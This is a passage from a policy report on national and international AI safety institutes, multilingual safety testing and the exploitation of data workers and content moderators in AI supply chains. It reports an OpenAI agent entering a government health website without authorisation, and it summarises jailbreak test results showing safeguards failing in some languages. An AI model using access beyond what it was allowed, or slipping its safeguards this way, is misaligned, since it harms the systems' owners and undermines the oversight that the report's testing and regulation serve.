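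By September 2026 the unions were asking for more. Melissa Donnelly, the new ACTU secretary, called for a licensing system for AI models, with regular safety audits, compulsory reporting of major incidents, heavy penalties and, as a last resort, bans. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, Donnelly (2026) thought a "beefed-up" institute was the natural body to run the system. In November she told a parliamentary inquiry that existing rules did not protect employees well enough from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI without proper consent. Sugue (2026), in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*, reports that she also asked for a regulator with power to enforce labour protections where employers use AI.

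The government soon moved in that direction, though a security breach was the immediate reason. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a health department website without authorisation, and the company did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026), an Associated Press report. Companies would have to maintain security throughout a model's development and use, and quickly report incidents in which a model behaved against its developer's intentions. They would face financial penalties, which the government had not yet set. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that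 the rules would require independent checks of frontier models.

The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* linked the plan to jobs. The airline Qantas had announced on the same day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it used more AI. None of the duties reported so far would stop an employer from doing that.

Both the unions and the ministers have talked almost only about workers in Australia. Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to shape AI "in Australia's interests" and describes its work as keeping Australians safe. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to bring in AI "the Australian way", without "undercutting conditions". The unions' focus is understandable, since their members are in Australia and pay them to defend Australian jobs. The ACTU has an aid agency, Union Aid Abroad, which supports workers' organisations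 in developing countries, but the unions have not connected the institute with that work in their statements about it.

Charlton came close to making the connection in *Speech to AI Summit*, which he gave in New Delhi. He recalled how shearing machines arrived in Australia in the 1880s and how shearers went on strike in the 1890s over who would gain from new technology. He argued that technology alone had not improved their conditions, and concluded that workers need a meaningful voice in how AI is "designed, deployed and governed". He did not mention data workers, but they help to make AI, so his argument applies to them at least as well as to an office worker whose employer buys a chatbot.

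### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office is both a safety institute and a regulator. One of its five specialised units deals with AI safety, runs evaluations and represents the office at meetings with other institutes. Officials elsewhere in the office help apply the EU's AI Act across the member states and investigate possible breaches. They can ask a company to correct a breach. Digital Watch puts the office's set-up funding at €46.5 million.

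The Act also makes the office's mandate harder to narrow. It defines the systemic risks of general-purpose models to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Discrimination is a breach of fundamental rights, so the office cannot treat it as outside its remit. A British minister ended his institute's work on bias with a letter, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to do the same in the EU.

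The Act applies to foreign companies but mainly protects people in Europe. An American developer must obey it to sell a model in the EU, but under the Act a risk is systemic only if it significantly affects the EU market. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice only in Swahili would probably fall outside that definition. Users in Kenya might still benefit if the developer improved the model everywhere to satisfy European officials.

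The office can also learn more about how a model was made than a body that only runs tests. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training data, including its sources and how they selected and cleaned it, and give this documentation to the office on request. An official could learn from it that a company had filtered millions of violent images, but the Act does not require the company to record who looked at those images, what it paid them or whether they had psychological support.

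A wide legal mandate may have drawbacks. Digital Watch suspects that the safety unit will respond slowly to new dangers because it sits in a large hierarchy, but gives no example of a delay. Oliver Ilott, who directed the British institute in 2024, objected to making one institution responsible for all the risks of AI. He compared it to "duplicating government itself" and wanted each part of government to handle the risks in its own field. Europe's arrangement partly meets his objection, because the safety unit can specialise while colleagues in the same office enforce the law. His division of labour also requires some other body to be responsible for each harm, and it is hard to name one that is responsible for the treatment of data workers in another country.

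### Kenya's seat in the Network

Kenya was not among the ten countries that agreed in Seoul to link their institutes, but its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the Network's first meeting in November 2024. Kenya had no institute of its own, and neither did any other African country in 2025, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

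In their account, the closest thing Kenya has to a mandate is a passage in the government's Digital Masterplan. It requires assurance, before people use AI widely, that the technology works safely, securely and in a controlled and well-understood way. Like the British founding paper, the passage is about finished systems. Even so, Kenya had done more than its neighbours. In an index of 41 African countries, researchers found some activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in 11. Only in Kenya did they find all three kinds they looked for: government frameworks, government actions and work by groups outside government. They collected the data between 2021 and 2023, so some countries have probably done more since.

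Kenya is the Network member most obviously connected with harm in AI production, because Kenyans label data and moderate content for foreign technology companies. Its government therefore has a reason to ask the Network to consider those workers, but it may keep quiet because companies might send the work to another country if Kenya alone demanded better conditions. Kenya has spent years attracting outsourced work, and the industry's association counts almost two million digital workers there, though that figure includes much more than data work. The risk of losing work would be smaller if several countries that supply data workers made the demand together, but in 2025 Kenya was the only African state in the Network.

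### The proposal for an African institute

Segun and his co-authors, most of whom work at African institutions, want a single AI safety institute for the continent. It would test models that Africans develop, study the risks of AI in the region and advise governments. They also propose a human rights approach to AI policy, public education, an early warning system that works in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum.

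They follow the International AI Safety Report in sorting risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects, but do not formally rank them. Their plan for the early warning system gives a better idea of what they would tackle first. They want it to detect AI-generated fake content and large-scale attempts to manipulate public opinion. One of their examples is OpenAI's ban on the accounts of a group that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election.

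Some of this overlaps with the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, which also studies manipulation and criminal misuse. The African agenda discusses terrorist propaganda and fraud by voice cloning. It has no separate heading for chemical and biological weapons, which both the British and American governments put near the top of their lists. It does have one for bias, which Britain removed from its institute's work. The agenda also raises concerns that developers train frontier models on Western data and that AI safety research has largely ignored languages with little digital material.

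The British and American mandates treat the state as the protector, but Segun and colleagues also fear what African governments might do with AI. They point to Uganda, where police claimed that facial recognition had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects, and where activists were wary of the government's human rights record. They also count dependence on foreign companies, Chinese or American, as a risk in itself. The American centre looks for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but an African institute that shared these concerns would have to look for it in American systems too.

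An African AI safety institute would struggle at first to run complex tests of frontier models, because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and recommends that the institute secure more computing power. The institute would also need access to the models. No leading developer is based in Africa, so African officials would have less influence over the companies than British or American officials do.

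The paper's list includes labour, mainly in the form of job losses. Kenya, Ghana and other English-speaking countries have built up outsourcing industries, and the paper warns that AI will make it cheaper for firms in rich countries to do without them. The telecoms company MTN, for example, has introduced a chatbot to answer customers' questions, which has affected how many call centre staff it employs. Women and people who find work through online platforms are especially exposed. The paper does not discuss what data workers earn or how the work affects them. Its authors may see little advantage in drawing attention to the faults of outsourced work because they fear it will disappear, although better conditions and more jobs are not always in conflict.

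The paper comes closer to harm in production when it discusses waste. Growing demand for AI leads companies to replace their chips and other hardware, and some of the discarded equipment ends up at dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Accra, Ghana. Electronic waste endangers the health of millions of Africans who work in informal recycling. These workers are part of the AI supply chain in a broad sense, at the end of the hardware's life. However, AI accounts for only some of the waste, and the paper does not estimate how much.

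The proposed forum could also help data workers. One of its tasks would be to negotiate collectively with global technology companies for "fair terms" and better safeguards. These are intended for African users and systems, but governments could add pay and working conditions to the agenda. A joint position would reduce the risk that companies move the work from one African country to another.

### Which mandate comes nearest to data workers abroad?

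The Australian and Canadian founding documents do not cover the pay, safety or treatment of data workers abroad. The evidence for the other countries is weaker because it comes mostly from summaries, but those summaries contain no such task either.

Australia's mandate comes closest to a wider task in its wording. Officials list workers' rights among the areas of law that protect people from AI-related harms. They have also told the institute to monitor real-world harms and check whether regulators respond. But the institute can only support existing Australian law, and its stated purpose is to protect Australians. It would have reason to examine a data-labelling firm in Nairobi only if Australian law held companies responsible for conditions at their foreign suppliers.

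The EU's AI Office has more useful powers because it can already demand documents about training data from companies outside Europe. The EU could cover data workers by adding a few questions to an existing form, but it would have to change the law to make companies answer them.

This may be easier in Australia, where the new standards were still only a plan in November 2026. The government wants companies to keep a model secure at every stage of its development, including the stages that involve data workers. The ACTU has asked for AI to be "developed, deployed and trained in the interests of working people". If it meant working people everywhere, it could ask the government to cover data workers' conditions in the same standards.

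## What do the institutes do together, and for whom?

The institutes mostly work together on how to test AI. Since November 2024, the Network's members have run three joint exercises, agreed on some rules for good testing and written a guide for other testers. Poorer countries get some benefit from this work, mainly from an exercise that covered languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. But each member works under its own government's mandate, and the Network's announcements have not repeated its promise to involve countries "at all levels of development" since it changed its name.

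### From Seoul to San Diego

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the parties that agreed to cooperate at the Seoul summit: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, they agreed to support safety institutes, share resources and data, and develop international standards for "safe and equitable" AI.

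Six months later, the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. Kenya joined, while Germany and Italy did not take seats of their own, so the Network had ten members (nine countries and the EU). Kenya was the only member that was not rich. In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and inclusion. To promote inclusion, members planned to "actively engage" countries in all regions and at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools. They also hoped that a common approach to safety would let "countries at all stages of development" share in the benefits of AI.

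The members worded each promise so that they could opt out of it. They agreed to pursue the priorities "in line with our mandates", and all four paragraphs contain the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A government could sign this and still have its institute work only on domestic security.

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the purpose as building shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. According to the press release, better measurement would increase public trust and therefore the use of AI, which would bring jobs and business opportunities. Inclusion is not among the stated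 aims, although Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to unlock the benefits of AI "for everyone". The press release also describes the members as "representing major global economies", which hardly fits Kenya.

A press release carries less weight than a mission statement, and the members may still hold their 2024 priorities, since the British government did not say that they had withdrawn any. But the coordinator chose to emphasise measurement and adoption.

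The aim in 2024 was to help a wider range of people take part in the science themselves. One part of that aim survived as technical advice. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on evaluation. UK AISI, the British institute, lists them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most concern method, such as setting clear objectives, describing tests so that others can repeat them, and including estimates of uncertainty. The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. A tester in London can follow that advice without involving anyone who lives where people speak those languages.

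The members planned to meet again at India's AI summit that month, and in July they met companies and civil society groups in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference. By then they had finished their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the guide's advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping proper logs. The next guides will focus particularly on AI agents. The Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant for third-party evaluators, the independent testers that businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it" will need.

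The United States is still a member, and announced the February agreement in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But it is not among the participants listed for the second and third joint exercises in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Neither government explains the absence. The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

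### Two models in ten languages

The second exercise, dated February 2025, did the most for people outside the richest countries. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

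Singapore's institute led the exercise and ran the tests on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The tests were in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts. 400 concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and another 48 asked for private or sensitive information. The remaining 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, such as an instruction to keep a password secret. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages were tested on only part of the set, with 248 prompts in Farsi and 148 in Cantonese.

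A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether the tested model had refused. People from the participating institutes checked its judgments. Kenya's team covered Kiswahili, for example, and Canada's covered Cantonese and Farsi. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems.

On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to jailbreak prompts only about half the time. The Korean team found 98 jailbreak prompts that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than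 in their best other language.

The models also had trouble making sense in the languages with less digital text. When asked in Kiswahili what to do about a hacked online tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions. The models answered other Kiswahili prompts in English or just repeated them. A question in Telugu about a Japanese man's family produced gibberish followed by two copies of a biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Some failures were easier to miss. When a user asked about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the English answer was to keep away and report it, while the Farsi answer was to talk to the neighbour.

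The AI judge was not reliable enough to replace people. Its verdicts differed from theirs in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. This unreliability matters most in languages for which an institute has few people to check the results, because those are the languages where the institute would most like to use an AI judge.

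Kiswahili speakers in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda now have some evidence that a model's safeguards may fail in their language, and researchers there can download the prompts and testing software for free. Telugu speakers benefit too, although India does not belong to the Network. But the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm in Kiswahili, and Vij and colleagues call them only "Model A" and "Model B", so a Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot for its website could not learn from the paper which one to avoid.

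The institutes also translated their test material from existing collections made elsewhere, so some prompts were about Japanese celebrities. A set written in Nairobi might have included more prompts about mobile payment fraud. Most results come from a single run with few human raters, and both models are now old. The paper has useful advice for developers, such as training and testing models on material written in the languages of the countries where they sell them. Among the members, only the EU can make developers follow this advice, and only for models on the EU market.

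The exercise depended on people reading and rating chatbot answers, which many data workers also do for a living. Vij and colleagues discuss these raters as a source of error, and want more raters, from more varied backgrounds, with clearer instructions. They were studying the quality of the ratings, so they had little reason to ask about the raters' working conditions.

### What governments share and what they hold back

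A government that cares only about its own citizens still has a good reason to take part in such an exercise. Someone in Leeds who wants a model to ignore its safeguards can translate the request into Korean with a free tool, so the Korean team's results are useful to the British police. Sharing the results takes little effort, and South Korea can still use them afterwards.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues for sharing information from the point of view of the British and American institutes. If institutes agree on how to test and what counts as a serious risk, AI companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers find it harder to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness also builds trust, which may matter if governments later need to cooperate more closely. With good tools, more institutes can work on the same problems.

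The risks come from leaks, because a method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could help a criminal or a rival government as well as a tester. Companies may also stop lending models to an institute that shares their secrets. Thurnherr would therefore ask whether a useful piece of information could, if leaked, speed up the development of more capable AI or endanger national security, and whether it contains a company's secrets. The table compares her answers with what the Network's members have published together.

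| Advice | Kinds of information | Joint publications |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the whole Network | Standards for evaluation and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Points of agreement on evaluation, a guide to good practice |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results for released models | Results of joint exercises, with the two models' names removed in the multilingual one |
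| Keep back, or share only with close allies | Test results and access before a model's release, companies' secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | None known |

The members have stayed close to this advice, though they may not have read it. In February 2026 they listed what to share as one of their open questions. Canada's institute later addressed that question in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper for the Network. The institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks, and details of successful jailbreaks.

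This division makes sense for preventing leaks, but it works badly for countries without AI developers. A hospital in Mombasa would gain most from a warning before a dangerous model came out, but Thurnherr would keep that information from most of the Network. An institute might instead share a short warning without the technical details. She allows for something similar with cyberattacks, where a less detailed report might be safe to share.

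She also mentions some drawbacks of sharing that are unrelated to secrecy. Preparing information for others takes staff time. If every institute uses the same methods, nobody may notice when a method is wrong. The Japanese and Australian reruns in the multilingual exercise were a small safeguard against this.

Some cooperation involves only two institutes. For example, NIST lists a joint exercise by the British and American institutes in 2026. But even Britain lost access to new American models for 17 days that autumn, and Kenya would not have had access at all.

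Rivalry also affects what the public gets to see. The models named in NIST's list of recent news about the American centre come from DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese companies. That fits the centre's instruction to assess adversaries' AI. People in other countries who use Chinese models can benefit from the reports, but they get less help with American models. The same list shows that the centre has resumed at least some publishing after its halt, with practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

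### Systems already in use

The strongest criticism of the institutes' work for poorer countries comes from people who audit AI. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits of AI in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, although researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

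Their best example is a system that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk, so that local offices could decide whom to help first. Its developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1. The auditors found that, at the risk score that triggered an alert, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the state later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had excluded that age group from the training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

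A safety institute would probably never have looked at that system, because it was a statistical model for one country's welfare offices, not a frontier model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes watch for future dangers from frontier models and are not responsible for checking systems already in use. Rich countries have other checks. A 2024 British government study counted 524 firms that sell AI-checking services. Much of the Network's guide for independent testers will therefore help places that already have such testers.

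Several details in the paper are wrong. It gives the Network eleven members, including two from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. The Network has ten members, and eleven is the number of signatories in Seoul. Singapore is part of the Global South only by location, since it is one of the richest countries in the world. Leaving it out strengthens the paper's point, because Kenya is then the only poorer member.

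They also treat the International AI Safety Report as the Network's first report, and criticise the Network because the report gives no directions for evaluating AI in the Global South. But Digital Policy Alert lists the report among the shared references in the Seoul agreement, which predates the Network by six months, and Kyle described it to MPs as "led by Yoshua Bengio". The Network's own output includes the multilingual exercise, with Kenya's chapter on Kiswahili. This contribution is small, but it is the kind of work the critics say is missing.

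Their broadest claim, that the institutes' mandates "include no post-deployment monitoring" (checks on AI after its release), is false as worded. Australia's institute has the task of monitoring harms from AI in use, and the EU's AI Office can investigate models already on the market. The American centre has also studied the subject. NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of research to describe how people monitor AI after release and what makes it difficult. Singapore's institute wrote a paper for the Network on testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them.

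A narrower version of the claim is true. NIST described how others might monitor AI but did not itself start monitoring the systems that decide who gets welfare in Peru or credit in Ghana. The Australian and European work is for people in Australia and Europe. None of the known mandates would have led anyone to inspect the child-welfare system.

It is less clear that safety institutes should do this. Their staff know frontier models, but auditing a welfare system requires people who know the country's records and its social workers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard turn mainly to development banks, aid agencies and foundations, which pay for many of these systems and could make an independent audit a condition of funding. They have an interest in this, because their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and produced much of their evidence. But their reasoning is sound. The institution funding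 the child-welfare system prompted the audit, and the auditors got broad access to the data as a result.

### Burnham's four principles

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a wider agreement than the Network's. He set out four principles for it on 30 November 2026, at the House of Commons Liaison Committee hearing where he read from the institute's warning letter (official transcript, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

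The principles are control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. On "AI for good", Burnham wanted to get the most benefit from AI while keeping the models in the hands of "good actors", according to the transcript posted by Byrne, the MP questioning him.

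Byrne asked whether companies would accept this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies were worried about the pace of progress and thought governments should intervene. That may be true, but companies willing to accept rules in general might still not let an inspector publish something embarrassing.

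Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, the Prime Minister's Office announces in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at that meeting. Burnham hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, although The Straits Times reported that he accepted the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

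The G20 would bring in governments that the Network leaves out, including those of China, India and Brazil. Kenya and Singapore don't have their own G20 seats, though the African Union has one. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. His offer is more generous than anything in the San Diego announcement, but he did not say which countries could use it or who would pay. Two months earlier, in a letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) had called the safety of the British people the government's "overriding priority". An institute with limited staff may find it hard to both protect the British people and help other countries when several new models arrive at once.

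The principles deal mainly with cross-border risk, one of the three meanings of "global concerns". Control, openness about danger and outside checks would help people in any country if an AI system escaped its operators or helped someone attack a power grid.

They only partly cover harm that arises when people use AI. Developers might have to report dangerous medical advice from a chatbot if governments define "incident" broadly enough. Burnham did not mention bias or languages. His wish to keep models away from bad actors could make this kind of harm harder to study if governments acted on it by restricting downloads. Singapore and Kenya could test Mistral Large and Gemma 2 without asking a company's permission because anyone can download those models.

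None of the four principles covers harm done in producing AI. The compact is still a plan, and governments could add working conditions to it. But Burnham described the independent experts as checking how developers manage the risks of their models. The experts could do that well without learning who labelled the training data or what those workers earned.

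## What is known about labour exploitation in AI supply chains?

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and a deal can be exploitative even if it leaves that person better off than no deal. Payslips and contracts show that some data workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour doing work for one of the best-known AI companies, and a psychiatrist has diagnosed mental illness in more than 140 former content moderators in the country. It is much less clear how common such conditions are across the industry. Much of the detailed evidence concerns one outsourcing firm, Sama, because a reporter obtained its documents and former workers took it to court.

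### From OpenAI to a desk in Nairobi

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of snippets of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide. OpenAI needed labelled examples of such material to train a filter to recognise it, and later built the filter into ChatGPT. Time magazine published the story in January 2023. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the roughly three dozen people who did the work.

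OpenAI's contracts set Sama's hourly rate, and Sama decided how much of it to pay its workers. The most junior labellers had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission if they met speed and accuracy targets. The companies disputed several of Perrigo's findings.

| Point | Documents and workers | Companies' replies |
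|---|---|---|
| Price OpenAI paid Sama | $12.50 an hour | Sama: this also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders |
| Workers' pay after tax | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour for junior labellers, up to $2 for those who checked their work | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Sama: individual and group sessions at any time |
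| Responsibility for pay, targets and counselling | Sama ran the teams | OpenAI: it set no productivity targets, and Sama managed pay and mental health care |

At the lowest rate, a labeller took home about $11.90 for a nine-hour shift, slightly less than OpenAI paid Sama for one hour of work. Sama had to pay for offices and supervisors out of the difference, and nothing published shows how much profit was left.

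The pay looks less extreme, though still low, when compared with local wages. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The labellers' figures are after tax and the receptionist's is probably before tax, so the real gap was small. Sama was paying roughly the legal minimum for ordinary office work to people who spent the day reading about rape and murder. One of them described the experience to Perrigo as "torture" and said he kept having visions of a scene he had read.

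The evidence on pay is strong because payslips support it. The evidence on health is weaker because it comes from four people who chose to speak to a reporter, and they may have suffered more than colleagues who did not. The dispute over workload is unresolved. It matters because a worker with 70 passages to read has more than twice as long for each one as a worker with 150.

A second project shows how two companies can miscommunicate instructions. Early in 2022, OpenAI asked Sama to collect sexual and violent images, and Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication.

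Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Managers said they did not want to expose staff to such material again, and workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Their reply is part of the evidence, but whether people can be wronged by a low-paid job they want to keep is an ethical question.

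### Why the client can say it employs nobody there

OpenAI and the labellers both had contracts with Sama, but the labellers had no contract with OpenAI. Labour law places most of its duties on the employer, so OpenAI could truthfully say that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. But the price OpenAI paid limited the wages Sama could afford, and OpenAI chose the text that the labellers had to read.

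Large technology companies outsource much of their content moderation. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* names Amazon, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft among the clients, and Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance among the contractors, which concentrate the jobs in countries with lower wages. The union federation argues that this arrangement shields the clients from direct responsibility. It has an interest in saying so, but Meta has relied on its use of contractors in court to deny such responsibility.

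Contractors and clients also limit what outsiders can learn. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and Perrigo could not establish whether other firms had worked on the same filter. Sama's workers have had to sign confidentiality agreements. A regulator tracing a dataset to the people who labelled it would therefore need documents from at least two companies, probably in two countries.

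Workers on online platforms may not even have a local employer. They open an account and are paid for each small task. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut down thousands of accounts in African countries, according to a report by Mophat Okinyi for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research and write about their own jobs. Kenya's Employment Act required Sama to notify the authorities and its staff when it cut jobs in Nairobi two years later, but people who have only a platform account usually have no right to such notice.

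### What do the surveys add?

Researchers have also studied companies other than Sama. Fairwork, an Oxford research project, scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its *Understanding the Labour Behind AI* lists low pay, insecure contracts, opaque management and limited worker voice among the problems the project has identified. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that it surveyed more than 700 workers on digital labour platforms, and that none of the 15 platforms it assessed did better than the "bare minimum".

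Fairwork's scores are broader evidence than a story about one contractor, but they describe platforms' practices and do not measure the share of workers who have been cheated or harmed. Platforms earn points only where there is evidence that they meet a standard, so a platform that cannot prove its good practice scores no better than one that has none. Some of these platforms also carry online work that has little to do with AI. Fairwork has since developed a certification scheme for companies, which gives it an interest in the demand for such scores, although companies with poor scores would be unlikely customers.

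The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). The workers reported post-traumatic stress, drug dependency, exploitative contracts and retaliation against unions. Brookings cites a narrower result from Equidem's research, in which 76 workers from Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, such as anxiety and depression. Fewer than 60 workers may have been affected, because one person can report several incidents.

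Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock, on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), which collects allegations against companies and their responses. Support can be poor even when a contract requires it, as the dispute over counselling at Sama suggests. OpenAI denied the claims more directly, but it was the client and relied on its own investigation.

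The reports of the Data Workers' Inquiry go into more personal detail. Botlhokwa Ranta writes about women, mothers and migrants who moderated content at Sama, and Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan writes about drug dependency among moderators. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former moderator, has designed a mental health programme for data workers. Insiders like these know which questions to ask, and colleagues may tell them things they would keep from a stranger. But they also have grievances of their own, and their samples are small. The Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) draws on eleven workers. It shows that some of this work happens in Britain, where a British safety institute could study it without going abroad.

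Equidem and the Inquiry both depended on people who were willing to talk. Workers with a complaint have more reason to come forward than contented workers, which would make conditions look worse than they are. But confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal can silence the people with the most to report, which would make conditions look better than they are. It is hard to say which effect is larger, because nobody outside the companies has a complete list of data workers to sample at random.

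For the same reason, nobody knows how many data workers there are. Fairwork refers to "millions", but it includes warehouse logistics workers as well as people who label data, moderate content and evaluate models. The Kenyan outsourcing association's count of digital workers is similarly broad. Totals also depend on whether researchers count everyone with an account on a platform or only those who earn a living from it, and a person with accounts on three platforms may be counted three times. The most reliable numbers are small and come from redundancy notices and lawsuits.

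None of these counts includes the people who produce the hardware. In 2016 Amnesty International reported that children as young as seven were working in cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Data centres use some cobalt in backup batteries, but far more goes into phones and cars, so AI can account for only a small part of that harm. AI is more closely linked to harm in chip factories. Samsung, a leading maker of the memory chips that AI systems need, apologised in 2018 to people who had fallen ill after working in its chip and display plants, and agreed to compensate them.

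### The health of content moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a 2025 study, reports that content moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether to remove something, and that some make thousands of these decisions in a shift. It also cites extensive research on police officers and social workers showing that exposure to other people's suffering can lead to trauma symptoms, depression and anxiety. This research gives reason to think that moderators are likely to be harmed, even without any evidence from Kenya.

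Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama. The diagnoses came out of a lawsuit, and the moderators' lawyers filed them with the labour court on 4 December 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). Kanyanya said in an affidavit that many of the moderators were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*.

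A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence than a questionnaire, but these diagnoses cannot show what proportion of all moderators become ill, because everyone he examined was connected with a lawsuit. They had also lost their jobs by then, and some of the foreigners had lost their work permits, which could explain part of the depression and anxiety. Unemployment is a less convincing explanation for PTSD, since that diagnosis requires exposure to a traumatic event. Under the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, exposure through a screen counts only when it is part of a person's work.

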